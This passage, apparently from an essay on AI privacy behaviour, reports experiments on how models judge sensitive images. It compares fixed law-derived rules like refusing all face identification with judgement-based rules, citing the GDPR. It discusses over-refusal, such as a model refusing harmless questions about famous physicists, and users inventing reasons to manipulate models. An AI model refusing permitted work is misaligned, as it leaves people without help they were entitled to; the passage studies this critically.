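Chen and colleagues also examined each model's internal state just before it began to answer. A simple statistical test of that state predicted the appropriate level of detail 54 to 59 per cent of the time, while the models' answers were right 28 to 47 per cent of the time. The internal state apparently contained information about a picture's sensitivity that the models did not use. When the researchers shifted the state towards the predicted level of detail during the answer, Llama's accuracy rose to 54.3 per cent without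 retraining.

Larger models show a similar gap. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 chose the right level of detail 64.7 per cent of the time when it had a summary of the guidelines and a list of options, compared with 45.3 per cent when it simply answered the question. Showing it three similar pictures, each with the correct decision, also reduced how often it revealed too much. A model can therefore identify roughly what a rule requires and still not apply it in ordinary conversation.

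These experiments compared instructions, examples and internal adjustments, but did not compare training on a bare rule with training on the same rule and its reasons. To test Anthropic's claim directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same face refusals and give only one of them the explanation. They could then ask both copies to identify strangers from lanyards, front doors and anonymous letters, and to answer pupils' harmless questions about landmarks and dead physicists. If reasons help, the copy given the explanation should refuse more of the requests to identify strangers and fewer of the harmless questions.

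### The defence of law-derived rules

A rule such as "do not identify people by their faces" is easy to audit. A tester can collect a thousand portraits, ask the model who is in them and count the refusals. OpenAI tested GPT-4V in a similar way. Customers can also predict how the model will respond before they build a product. A rule requiring a model to respect the norms of a setting is harder to audit, because people must first agree on those norms, and a company accused of a bad decision can say the case was close.

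Fixed rules also hold up better when users lie. If a model will name a stranger for a good enough reason, people will invent reasons it cannot check. Askell and colleagues cite this kind of manipulation as a reason for firm commitments. The risk of such lies is probably the best argument for refusing to name private individuals even when some requests are innocent, though it is a weak argument for refusing to name Curie.

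The laws are also broader than the rules that developers have taken from them. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes "behavioural characteristics" as well as faces, and its ban on biometric processing applies when the purpose is to identify someone. If a developer had based its rule on that purpose instead of on faces, the rule would already have covered voices once its model could process audio, and perhaps prose once the model could recognise authors.

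Even that rule would not cover the runner's jacket or the view from someone's window. The GDPR deals with these through general requirements, such as the requirement that a company relying on legitimate interest weigh the interests involved. A developer turning this part of the law into model behaviour would have to teach the model to weigh those interests too, which is much closer to the judgement Anthropic wants from Claude than to a list of forbidden data.
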